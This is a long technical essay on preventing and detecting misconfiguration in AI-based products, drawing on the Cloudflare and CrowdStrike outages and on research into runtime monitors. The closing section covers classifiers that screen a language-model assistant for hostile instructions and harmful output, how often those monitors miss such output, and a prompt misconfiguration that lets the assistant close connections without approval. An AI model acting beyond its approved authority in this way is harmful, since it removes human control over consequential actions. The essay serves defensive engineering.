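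The cause took a long time to find, partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one otherwise. Internal errors rarely come and go like this, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time, and some engineers took this as a sign that somebody was attacking both the page and the network.

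| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic (Cloudflare also gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two affected services switch to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new files and test an old one |
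| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

An automated test found the problem within minutes, and once the team had tested an old file, they restored it everywhere in six minutes. They spent most of the three hours in between diagnosing the problem and preparing the repair. Automatic rollback can save much of that time because it restores the last working version before anyone knows what is wrong with the new one.

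### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and uses AI models to detect attacks. It also receives files of detection rules, which are separate from the AI models. One of these files made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in field 21, meaning "accept anything", so the program never tried to read the missing value. A rule released on 19 July required a specific value there. The program read past the end of its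 list and crashed, and because part of it ran inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike's validator checked new rule files, but it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. The company's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. It had stress-tested the rule type with one sample rule but did not repeat the test for each later rule. It also did not release rule files in stages.

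### What studies of configuration errors have found

Configuration changes cause a large share of outages at other companies too. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sampled thousands of incident reports from 2010 to 2017. New configurations triggered 31 percent of outages, new software 37 percent, and hardware 2 percent. In *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, Tang and colleagues (2015) report that thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day, and that configuration errors were a major source of outages.

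The share of incidents caused by configuration is less clear for AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorts 156 serious incidents at Microsoft by cause. About 60 percent came from the software that runs the models, about 20 percent from infrastructure, and the rest from model configuration and operations together. These categories probably understate the role of configuration, because they count wrong deployment templates as infrastructure and wrong alert settings as operations.

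Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, studied errors in settings that a product rarely uses. They call an error latent if the system does not detect it at startup and it shows up only later, when the system needs the setting. At one large US storage company, latent errors accounted for 48 percent of customers' configuration problems but 75 percent of the severe ones.

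Xu and colleagues then examined 182 reliability settings in six widely used programs, covering functions such as error handling, backup and switching to a spare machine. The share with no dedicated check at startup ranged from 14 percent in the database MySQL to 93 percent in the storage system HDFS. In HDFS, a typing mistake in the settings for switching to a spare could go unnoticed until the main machine failed. The switch would then fail too, and the whole service would go down.

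The hospital's traffic filter has settings of the same kind. The monitor's alarm address and the file with the fallback rules matter only once something else has gone wrong, while a wrong threshold may show up quickly because it affects every connection. A provider should make the filter test these two settings at every start, for example by sending a trial alarm and loading the fallback rules.

Xu and colleagues also built a tool, PCHECK, that writes such checks automatically. It finds the code that will eventually use a setting, runs a harmless copy of that code at startup, and reports any error. It caught more than 75 percent of 58 real latent errors. But PCHECK only detects values that cause a software error, so it would miss a threshold of 0.95 in the warehouse vehicle, which causes none. In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems*, Hu, Huang and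 Huang (2020) study settings like this, which are valid but make a system perform badly, and note that even careful administrators miss them.

### Checking the file

After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check configuration files from its own systems as carefully as it checks user input. Programmers routinely check user input but tend to trust files produced elsewhere in their own company. Cloudflare's query had produced good files until someone changed the permissions on the database it used.

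For the traffic filter, the provider might check each new release like this:

| Check | Example rule | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every feature has the name, type and position that the model expects | Two columns that have changed places |
| Size | The number of features matches the model, and the file is within 20 percent of its last size | Cloudflare's oversized file |
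| Duplicates | No feature appears twice | Cloudflare's file, whatever its size |
| Range | The threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.95, and no automatic block lasts longer than 15 minutes | The 24-hour block that locks out clinicians |
| Agreement between parts | The model, feature list and threshold carry the same release number | A new model with an old threshold |
| Agreement with the program | The file uses only inputs that the installed version supplies | CrowdStrike's field 21 |

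Even simple checks are worthwhile. Xu and colleagues cite a study at Facebook in which 42 percent of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents were "obvious" ones, such as typos.

Cloudflare's proxy had a size limit, and the code detected that the file exceeded it. But engineers had chosen the limit to save memory and set it at more than three times the number of features in use, so it could catch only gross errors. When the newer proxy detected the excess, it crashed. A check needs a planned response, usually to reject the new file, continue with the old one and alert somebody.

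The provider should run the checks before release and again on the customer's device, because the device may have an older program version than the provider assumes, or the file may change on the way. CrowdStrike's build tools now count the fields when engineers compile the program, and the program on the device checks the length of its list before reading from it.

### A trial run on recorded traffic

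A configuration file can pass every check in the table and still cause harm. For example, if a new model gives high scores to harmless traffic, a threshold of 0.8 is within range but has the opposite of its intended effect. The provider can detect this by running the complete product with the new configuration on recorded traffic and comparing its decisions with those of the current version.

Suppose the provider replays one million connections recorded over several days, and the current configuration blocks 400 of them. If the new one blocks 30,000, or only 2, the release stops until somebody can explain the change. A model could also block the same number of connections but the wrong ones, so the provider requires that every recorded bedside alarm gets through and that the filter still blocks a collection of known attacks. The recording has to include a shift change, or the test won't reveal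 false blocks on clinicians' log-ins.

The trial has to use the real program, in every version that customers still run. Cloudflare's file crashed one version of the proxy and silently corrupted the scores in another, so a test of either version alone would have missed one of these failures. CrowdStrike's validator checked the rule file against a written definition that misdescribed the program. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the error, because the crash came when the operating system next sent a routine message of the relevant type. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release and tests each field with a non-wildcard value.

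Testing the whole product can also catch faults that a test of the misconfigured stage alone could miss. *Configuring RAG Systems* (2026) finds that in AI systems that look up documents before they answer, a wrong setting in one stage can cause a failure in another.

The only attacks in recorded traffic are ones that somebody has already seen. In a hospital, the traffic can also contain patient data, so the provider may have to run the test inside the hospital or replace the message contents with invented ones.

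### Release in stages

In a staged release, a small group of customers gets the change first, and the rest follow only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare already did this for software. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes how the company's release system monitors each service while a new version spreads. A team might require that fewer than 0.1 percent of requests end in a server error over ten minutes. If the error rate rises where the new version is running, the system automatically restores the old one. Engineers test how quickly the system would react by running it on data from past incidents.

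Configuration changes bypassed this system. In its December 2025 resilience plan, Cloudflare explained that they went through a separate channel that reached 90 percent of its servers within seconds. The company concluded that such speed is often useful but rarely necessary.

Cloudflare's solution is Snapstone, which its *Code Orange* (2026) presents as part of a programme completed that spring. Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically rolls the change back if that health deteriorates. Teams can use it for any kind of configuration, from a data file to a single on-off switch. Before Snapstone, each team had to build this protection itself, and not all did. Cloudflare now expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system catches it. The company says that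 "most" internal configuration changes, rather than all, now spread gradually.

How much staging helps is easy to calculate. Suppose a release goes to 0.1 percent of customers, then 1 percent, then 10 percent, then everyone. The table applies this to a product on 8 million computers, roughly the number that crashed in the CrowdStrike incident, and to a traffic filter in 1,000 hospitals:

| When somebody notices the fault | Computers reached | Hospitals reached |
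|---|---|---|
| Instant release, at any time | 8,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release, at 0.1 percent | 8,000 | 1 |
| Staged release, at 1 percent | 80,000 | 10 |
| Staged release, at 10 percent | 800,000 | 100 |
| Staged release, after the last stage | 8,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the health checks have a 90 percent chance of catching a bad file at each stage, the average share of customers it reaches is:

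0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.009 × 10% + 0.001 × 100% = 0.37%

This comes to about 30,000 computers, or between three and four hospitals. But the calculation assumes that each stage gives another chance to detect the fault. If the health checks measure the wrong thing, they will miss the fault at every stage. Suppose 10 percent of bad files cause harm that the checks cannot detect. The average then rises to about 10.3 percent, or 103 hospitals. Improving detection of the other faults from 90 to 99 percent lowers it only to 10.1 percent.

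The older Cloudflare proxy returned no errors when it scored all traffic as zero, so a system that counted only server errors would have let the bad file through to every customer on that version. The provider of the hospital's filter should therefore measure what the filter is supposed to preserve. Good signals include the share of bedside alarms that arrive, the number of failed staff log-ins and the distribution of the model's scores.

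Each stage must also last long enough and include the right customers. A configuration that locks out clinicians at shift changes may look healthy for hours. If a fault appears at only 1 hospital in 100, a stage with five hospitals has about a 5 percent chance of including an affected hospital. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes how Meta goes further for some changes, using an entire data centre region as the test group.

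The first users to receive a new configuration bear more of the risk. Cloudflare releases software first to its own employees' traffic, then to customers who do not pay. The filter's provider can also start in its own offices, but that won't show how the configuration handles traffic from bedside monitors, which offices don't have. The first hospitals should agree to go first, and for the first day they can let the new configuration score traffic without blocking any of it.

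Staging is awkward for files that change constantly. Three ten-minute waits take half an hour, and in that time Cloudflare's database would have produced six more feature files. A provider can issue fewer files or roll out several at once, each a few steps behind the last. Building the safeguards is also risky. Cloudflare (2026) traced its outage of 20 February 2026 to a change made under the same resilience programme. The change was meant to replace a risky manual procedure with an automated one.

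### A last known good version

Rollback requires a usable earlier configuration. According to an ACM Queue article on Facebook's practice, developers tend to build systems that crash when an updated configuration is invalid, but Facebook preferred to keep the old configuration and alert the operator. Cloudflare has also adopted this approach, and considers letting traffic through or blocking it only when no usable old version exists.

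Going back one version can restore another bad one, as could have happened during the November outage, when good and bad files alternated. A provider should mark a version as good only after it has passed the checks and run without trouble for a set period. The provider should also save the model, feature list, calibration and threshold as one unit, because an old feature list can make a new model misread its inputs.

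The device itself needs to store the good configuration, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts may never stay up long enough to download a correction. The filter could treat each new configuration as provisional and automatically return to the saved one after two failed starts.

When a security product keeps an old version, its protection gradually becomes outdated. An alert should therefore go out when the filter rejects an update and again when its configuration passes a certain age, which would also reveal an expired update certificate.

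### Limits on who can change what

Many wrong settings come from people who had more access than their work required. The technician who services the warehouse vehicle may need to adjust the threshold within a narrow range, but doesn't need to be able to enter 0.95. In the hospital, an administrator can manage the list of exempt connections, while only the provider can change the feature list. Removing a bedside monitor from the exempt list could require a second person's approval. The monitor switch could turn itself back on after an hour, so a technician who forgets it causes a short gap rather than one lasting months.

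Such limits would not have prevented the November outage. The engineers who changed the database permissions were entitled to do so, and the change was reasonable, but nobody had accounted for a query elsewhere that depended on the old behaviour. Cloudflare has since written rules for its engineers. One requires every service to check that the systems it depends on are in the expected state, and another bans the programming shortcut that turned the feature-file error into a crash. AI reviewers check all code against the rules and send possible violations to a person.

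Restricting access too tightly slows repairs. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings either, because the login page relied on a service that had also failed. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services. The filter's provider needs similar backup access for administrators locked out by a false block.

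### Must security updates be instant?

The main objection to staged release is that it delays protection against attackers. Cloudflare sent out its feature file every few minutes because bots change their tactics quickly, and a hospital that gets new protection a day late is exposed for that day. Staged release can even help attackers, because once the first customers have a security patch, those still waiting for it are more at risk than before. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a Google finding that attackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs.

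Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December 2025, happened while engineers were rushing to protect customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They increased the amount of each request that the firewall examined from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and released this change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through the channel that reached every server within seconds.

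Switching off the tool exposed a years-old bug in the older proxy. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed. Automated alerts arrived within three minutes, but by then the change had been in place everywhere for two minutes.

So the urgent change went out gradually, but the change that caused the outage did not, even though it protected nobody and could have waited. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the off switch, but they had never used the switch on that type of rule. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to release such changes in stages but had not finished the work.

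A year later, the same conflict affected many more organisations. AI tools were finding software flaws faster than companies could comfortably repair them, and in mid-November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching, after which some systems did "not come back up". The agency said the network went offline during routine maintenance. Neither the government nor the companies found evidence of an attack or a common cause. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes security executive Yuval Itzchakov as saying that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. His account supports the case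 for caution, though the causes of several outages were still unclear.

A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 would disable every filter that installs it, and staging delays the average hospital by four hours. With 1,000 hospitals, instant release then disables an average of one hospital's filter per update:

0.001 × 1,000 = 1

Staging avoids most of that. If a disabled filter and a successful attack do equal harm, waiting four hours is better as long as the update would have prevented break-ins at fewer than about one hospital in that time. This is very likely for a routine update, but it may not be during a fast-moving ransomware outbreak. The average also leaves out the added harm when all the hospitals lose their filters at once.

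Probably only a minority of updates are that urgent. A researcher quoted by The Straits Times said that the industry had disclosed 100,000 software flaws in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them. That is about 1.4 percent, though the true figure is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed and others come later. A provider can therefore keep a fast route for a few updates and send the rest through the normal stages.

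The fast route should shorten the stages and keep the checks, because automated checks on a file take seconds and a replay of recorded traffic might take minutes. For the filter, the provider could allow it under four conditions:

- Attackers are already using the flaw, or a named person has recorded why they soon will.
- The update only adds detection rules, and leaves the exempt connections, the monitor and the fallback as they are.
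- The update has passed the file checks and the trial run, and has worked in at least a few hospitals for several minutes.
- Every filter holds a good version that it can restore without help from the provider.

The warehouse vehicle rarely needs a fast route for updates. Crouching workers do not adapt to the camera model, so the maker can run a new version in a few warehouses for weeks before releasing it to the others. A correction for a dangerous fault in the current version is more urgent, but the maker can slow or stop the vehicles while it tests the correction.

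Some faults stay hidden even after a long wait. Microsoft traced its November 2026 outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. Faults like this pass every check before release, so the product has to detect their effects while running.

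## Detecting errors while the system runs

A monitor can watch the model's inputs, the model itself, its outputs, or the surrounding service. Each position detects some wrong settings but misses others. For example, if the warehouse vehicle's threshold is wrongly set to 0.95, the camera pictures still look normal, so a check on the pictures can't find the error.

### Checks on the input

The simplest input checks test whether the sensor works. The vehicle can raise an alarm when pictures stop arriving, when a picture is completely black, or when two in a row are identical, which suggests that the camera has frozen. Range checks test single values. In the hospital's traffic filter, a packet count is always a whole number. If two columns are swapped and durations such as 0.37 seconds arrive as packet counts, the check detects the error almost at once. It misses the swap if both columns hold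 whole numbers of similar size.

Other input checks compare the surroundings with the operating limits. They often need additional sensors, because a picture may not show the vehicle's speed or position. The National Academies warn that a check that itself relies on machine learning, for example to recognise fog, will make its own mistakes. A light meter with a fixed limit is easier to verify. It can detect that a vehicle is working in a dark cold store, but not that a vehicle in a well-lit aisle is running the wrong model version.

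Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measure four properties of every training picture: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They then fit a statistical distribution to each property and cut off its extremes.

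Let Fⱼ(x) be the share of the distribution for property j that lies below the value measured in picture x. With a cut of 1 percent at each end, the monitor raises an alarm if, for any of the four properties,

Fⱼ(x) < 0.01 or Fⱼ(x) > 0.99

Grease on the vehicle's lens blurs the picture, so the amount of edges falls below its lower limit and the alarm goes off. The check on each property also flags about 2 percent of ordinary pictures, so the four together can flag up to 8 percent. The method misses the crouching worker in good light, because that picture is normal in all four properties.

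### Unusual data and wrong answers

A detector of unusual data answers a different question from the one a safety engineer cares about, which is whether the model's output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A perfect monitor would accept every input in D and reject all others. The boundaries of the training data differ from those of D, so a detector of unusual data can reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accept familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong.

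Even the boundary of "unusual" is unclear. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of test pictures, one model's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 percent. A safeguard that rejected all these pictures as unusual would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

They then tested how much safety a perfect detector of unusual data would provide. They paired each of three standard image datasets with nine sets of unusual data and ran two network designs on each pair, which gave 54 scenarios. The unusual data included objects of unknown types, images with altered brightness or blur, and deliberate attacks. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a detector that made no mistakes.

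Such a detector should work best on unknown objects, because the model can't name them correctly. Even with these, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the model's errors in at least half of the scenarios, and it did worse on altered pictures and attacks. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best ones at spotting unusual data were not always the best at spotting errors.

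A provider should therefore test a monitor on the model's actual mistakes. Monitors may also be easy to improve. Many learn what "normal" means from the training data, including pictures that the model still gets wrong after training. When Guérin and colleagues removed those pictures, one monitor's average share of detected errors rose from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

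### Uncertainty and disagreement

A monitor can also use the model's own confidence scores. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, neural networks are usually not well calibrated, but engineers can correct the scores afterwards. The National Academies note that this correction takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble what the product receives in use.

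Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn such scores into decisions with a statistical guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use one version to limit false alarms. Applied to the vehicle, it works like this:

1. The maker collects n encounters in which the camera model was right, and records the lowest confidence score in each.
2. The maker chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε.
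3. For any threshold λ, k is the number of these encounters that score below λ and would therefore have raised a false alarm.
4. The maker picks the highest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 encounters and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, k can be at most 9, so the maker sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new encounter in which the model is right is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent, chance of falling below the threshold. With fewer than 99 encounters, no threshold can guarantee that rate.

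The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so the maker has to measure missed errors separately. The guarantee also holds only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones, and a misconfiguration can break this condition. For example, if a technician fits a different camera, the old scores no longer apply, and the monitor may raise far too many alarms or almost none.

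Updating the threshold during use helps with gradual change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests this on monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task. With a target of 10 percent, false alarm rates mostly stayed between 8 and 9 percent, but they reached 19 to 37 percent when several changes happened at once. In one test, a monitor caught 94 percent of failures when it updated its threshold only after successful tasks, but only 29 percent when it also updated after failures, because those updates made failures count as normal.

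Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest combining models that view a scene from different perspectives, or training one model for several related tasks and checking whether its answers conflict. For the vehicle, one model could detect people while another detects free floor. If the second model reports an obstacle where the first reports nothing, at least one of them may be wrong. Such a conflict can reveal that an update installed the wrong version of one model.

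Two models that learned from the same pictures may still agree and both overlook the crouching worker. Uncertainty estimates help only if a later part of the system acts on them, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out. If the vehicle's controller receives only a list of detections, it cannot take the model's uncertainty into account.

### Checks on the output

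Some outputs are implausible regardless of the input. In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, a model estimates a pedestrian's speed at 35 km/h, so the system uses a redundant unit to verify the estimate. Other checks compare outputs over time, because people don't vanish or double in height between two pictures.

These checks are good at finding isolated errors, but they can miss a wrong threshold if they read the same filtered list as the controller. With the threshold at 0.95, a worker who scores 0.8 never appears on the list, so the checks have no disappearance to detect. The monitor should read the raw scores and keep its own threshold in a separate file.

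An independent sensor, such as the vehicle's distance sensor, can catch the same fault directly, because any disagreement between it and the camera model can trigger an alarm, whatever the cause. Averaging over many readings reveals smaller errors. If the camera is mounted lower than its calibration assumes, a single distance that is 20 centimetres too long could be measurement noise, but an average error of 20 centimetres over a thousand pallets is too consistent to be noise. The comparison fails when both sensors miss the object, for example when the camera model misses a person leaning into the aisle above the distance sensor's beam.

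Fixed rules prohibit certain actions by the product, whatever the model outputs. The hospital's filter might be barred from blocking a registered bedside monitor and from blocking more than 2 percent of a ward's devices at once. These rules limit the damage from an inverted threshold or swapped columns. They wouldn't detect a filter that blocks nothing, so the provider also needs a lower limit on blocks or a check on how the scores are distributed. A distribution check would have exposed the Cloudflare proxy that scored all traffic as zero.

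### Checks on the service

Some monitors ignore what the answers mean and check whether the right software is running and responding in time:

| Monitor | How it works | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The AI program sends a signal every 0.1 seconds, and a separate device reacts when the signals stop | A configuration file that crashes the program | A program that runs and gives wrong answers |
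| Latency | A clock measures the time from picture to detection | A model too large for the vehicle's computer | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Version check | The device compares its running model, settings and monitor switch with the approved list | A stale model, a mistyped threshold, a monitor left off | An approved configuration that is wrong |
| Known-answer test | The device regularly processes a stored input whose correct result is known | An inverted threshold, swapped columns, the wrong model | Faults in parts that the test bypasses |

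The known-answer test is the most useful of the four against misconfiguration because it checks the settings and the model together. Every few minutes, the vehicle could process a stored picture of a crouching worker, which the model should score at about 0.8, and check that the controller would brake. If the threshold were set to 0.95, the controller would not brake and the test would fail.

Such a test covers only the parts between where its input enters and where its result is checked. A stored picture bypasses the lens, so the test passes even when the lens is covered in grease. Placing a dummy beside the charging station would test the lens too. For the filter, the test could send a simulated bedside alarm and a harmless imitation of an attack every minute. It should then confirm that the alarm reaches the nurses' display and that the imitation attack is blocked. If it checks only the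 model's score, it can't detect a fault in the part that does the blocking.

Each of these monitors still has to meet the response deadline. A test that runs every five minutes can find a wrong threshold before anyone crouches in the aisle, but it can't protect a worker the model is already failing to detect.

### A comparison on runway pictures

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on one task. A camera on an aircraft takes pictures during landing, a model finds the runway in them, and a later step can calculate the aircraft's position from the result. Their framework assigns a monitor to each of three threats:

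- The operating-limits monitor rejects pictures taken under conditions for which nobody designed the model. It checks the aircraft's position and angle. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and may roll at most 10 degrees.
- The unusual-data monitor uses the rule described earlier, with brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. It covers pictures that are within the limits but unlike the training data.
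- The model-scope monitor looks for signs of an error inside the model. During training, it records the values in the last layer before the output for every correct detection, sorts them into groups and draws the smallest possible box around each group. It raises an alarm when a new detection falls outside all the boxes.

The monitors work in series. Checks on operating limits and unusual data come before the model runs, and the check on the model's scope comes after.

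The pictures came from LARD, a public collection of landing images generated with Google Earth. Dario and colleagues kept the 64 percent of its 12,212 training pictures that lay within the operating limits. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and used pictures of 5 more to tune it. They tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They counted a picture as an error if the model missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or marked something else.

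Without a monitor, the model was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test pictures. The table shows how the monitors changed this, with all figures as percentages of all test pictures:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
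| Limits and unusual data | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Limits and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Unusual data and model scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since each combination catches almost as many errors as the sum of what its members catch separately. Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors, but they also reject correct outputs for almost a third of all pictures.

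The result looks weaker when compared with chance. The unusual-data monitor rejects 19.1 percent of all pictures and catches 20.3 percent of the errors, hardly more than the 19.1 percent it would catch by rejecting the same share of pictures at random. The operating-limits monitor also barely beats chance, but there is another reason to use it, since nobody has shown that the model is safe outside its limits. Only the model-scope monitor clearly beats chance, rejecting 10.6 percent of the pictures and catching 19.8 percent of the errors.

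The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues damaged the test pictures with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The operating-limits monitor could not detect any of this, because the aircraft's position stayed the same. Here are five of the 15 cases, again as percentages of all pictures:

| Damage | Model wrong | Unusual data: errors caught | Unusual data: correct results rejected | Model scope: errors caught | Model scope: correct results rejected |
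|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The unusual-data monitor caught every error under strong brightness or noise because it rejected every picture. Rejecting everything is reasonable when a camera is broken, and Dario and colleagues accept it because such damage is rare. But in strong fog, the monitor rejected almost everything although the model was still right about 70 percent of the time. It also missed most errors under medium frosted-glass blur. The model-scope monitor did poorly with noise, probably because the damage also distorts the internal values it relies on.

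For a provider, the study supports using an input monitor against damaged sensors and a model-scope monitor against errors on normal pictures. But Dario and colleagues say their monitors still reject too many correct results for safety-critical use. They tested only on synthetic pictures, and their methods were deliberately simple, so better monitors might achieve more.

### Performance in each situation

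A monitor can also take into account how reliable the model is under current conditions. CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that rates a model separately for each situation, can supply this from records of successes and failures. In its simplest form, the estimated success rate is:

(successes + 1) / (observations + 2)

The added numbers pull the estimate towards one half when there is little data. For their road-scene detector, Herd and colleagues counted how many of the people in the pictures it found:

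| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure gives almost no information about fog. The estimate for fog is uncertain because it is based on 22 people, and the method reports that uncertainty alongside the rate. In another case, the detector missed the only truck in the data for a foggy night. A plain calculation gives a success rate of zero, while CUBICS gives one third and marks it as highly uncertain.

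The warehouse vehicle could use such records to drive more slowly wherever the estimate is low or uncertain. The records can also grow during use if another sensor shows whether the model was right. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides the observation among the possible situations. If rain is 80 percent likely, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to the failures in dry weather.

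The estimates are less useful when observations are assigned to the wrong situation. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned even a few clear-day observations to fog, the model looked better in fog than it was. The method is also slow to react to a new misconfiguration, because thousands of old successes outweigh the first few failures. It is better suited to deciding where to use the model than to raising emergency alarms.

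### A thousand false alarms for each true one

The runway model was wrong on one picture in five. Errors in a finished product should be much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose the model makes one real error in 100,000 inputs, and a monitor catches 99 percent of errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of correct results:

True alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

False alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

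Although the monitor is "99 percent accurate", only about one in a thousand of its alarms is real. If the vehicle processes 576,000 pictures per shift, the monitor raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To get one false alarm for each true one, the designer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

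Designers rarely achieve this with a single check, so they combine measures:

| Design | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|
| One monitor on every picture | About 1,000 |
| A second, independent monitor with the same rates must confirm each alarm | About 10 |
| One monitor, active only when the distance sensor reports an object within 2 m | About 10 |
| Both measures together | About 0.1 |

The figures for the distance sensor assume that it reports a nearby object in 1 percent of pictures and that all dangerous errors occur in those pictures. The figures for the second monitor assume that the two monitors raise false alarms independently. If a reflective jacket triggers a false alarm in both, the second monitor confirms the first one's mistake. Requiring several alarms in a row has the same weakness, because the jacket is still there in the next picture.

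Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that a first alarm could bring in a stronger, more expensive checker or a person. The National Academies recommend combining caution with further observation. If a vehicle can't identify an object far ahead, it can slow down and move closer until it can. A false alarm then delays the vehicle by a few seconds instead of bringing it to a full stop.

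Misconfigurations are easier to distinguish from false alarms than single errors are, because a misconfiguration affects many inputs at once. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of pictures should flag about 100 in 10,000, and if the pictures are independent, chance alone will rarely push the count above 130. If a greasy lens raises the count to 300, operators can tell that something has changed, even if they can't tell which alarms are real. Guérin and colleagues similarly mention tracking the alarm rate of detectors of unusual data over time as a sign of falling performance. Counting alarms this way delays detection, since 10,000 pictures take more than eight minutes to collect at 20 a second.

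### Classifiers around a language model

The filter's provider might add a language-model assistant that reads alerts and can close connections. Such products often use classifiers, smaller models that score text. An input classifier checks for hostile instructions before they reach the assistant, and an output classifier checks for harmful or wrong content before it reaches anyone else.

Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that score an output while a model is still writing it and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. How well the monitors worked depended mainly on the classifier they used. They caught almost all harmful outputs with a classifier trained on similar harmful texts, but fewer than 80 percent with Llama Guard, a ready-made classifier, on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers.

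Monitors can also use the probability that a language model assigns to each of its own words as a score, which takes almost no extra computation. On mathematical problems, with about 30 percent false alarms allowed, monitors based on these probabilities caught about half of the wrong solutions, while monitors based on a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90 percent. A simple threshold raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, earlier than more complex statistical tests, but the complex tests caught more errors in total.

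Classifiers can miss a misconfigured prompt. Suppose a new version of the prompt lacks the sentence that forbids the assistant from closing a connection without approval. The command to close a connection contains nothing hostile or offensive, so both classifiers let it pass. A fixed rule in the program that carries out the command would catch it by refusing any closure without a recorded approval.

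### Quality drops without a software error

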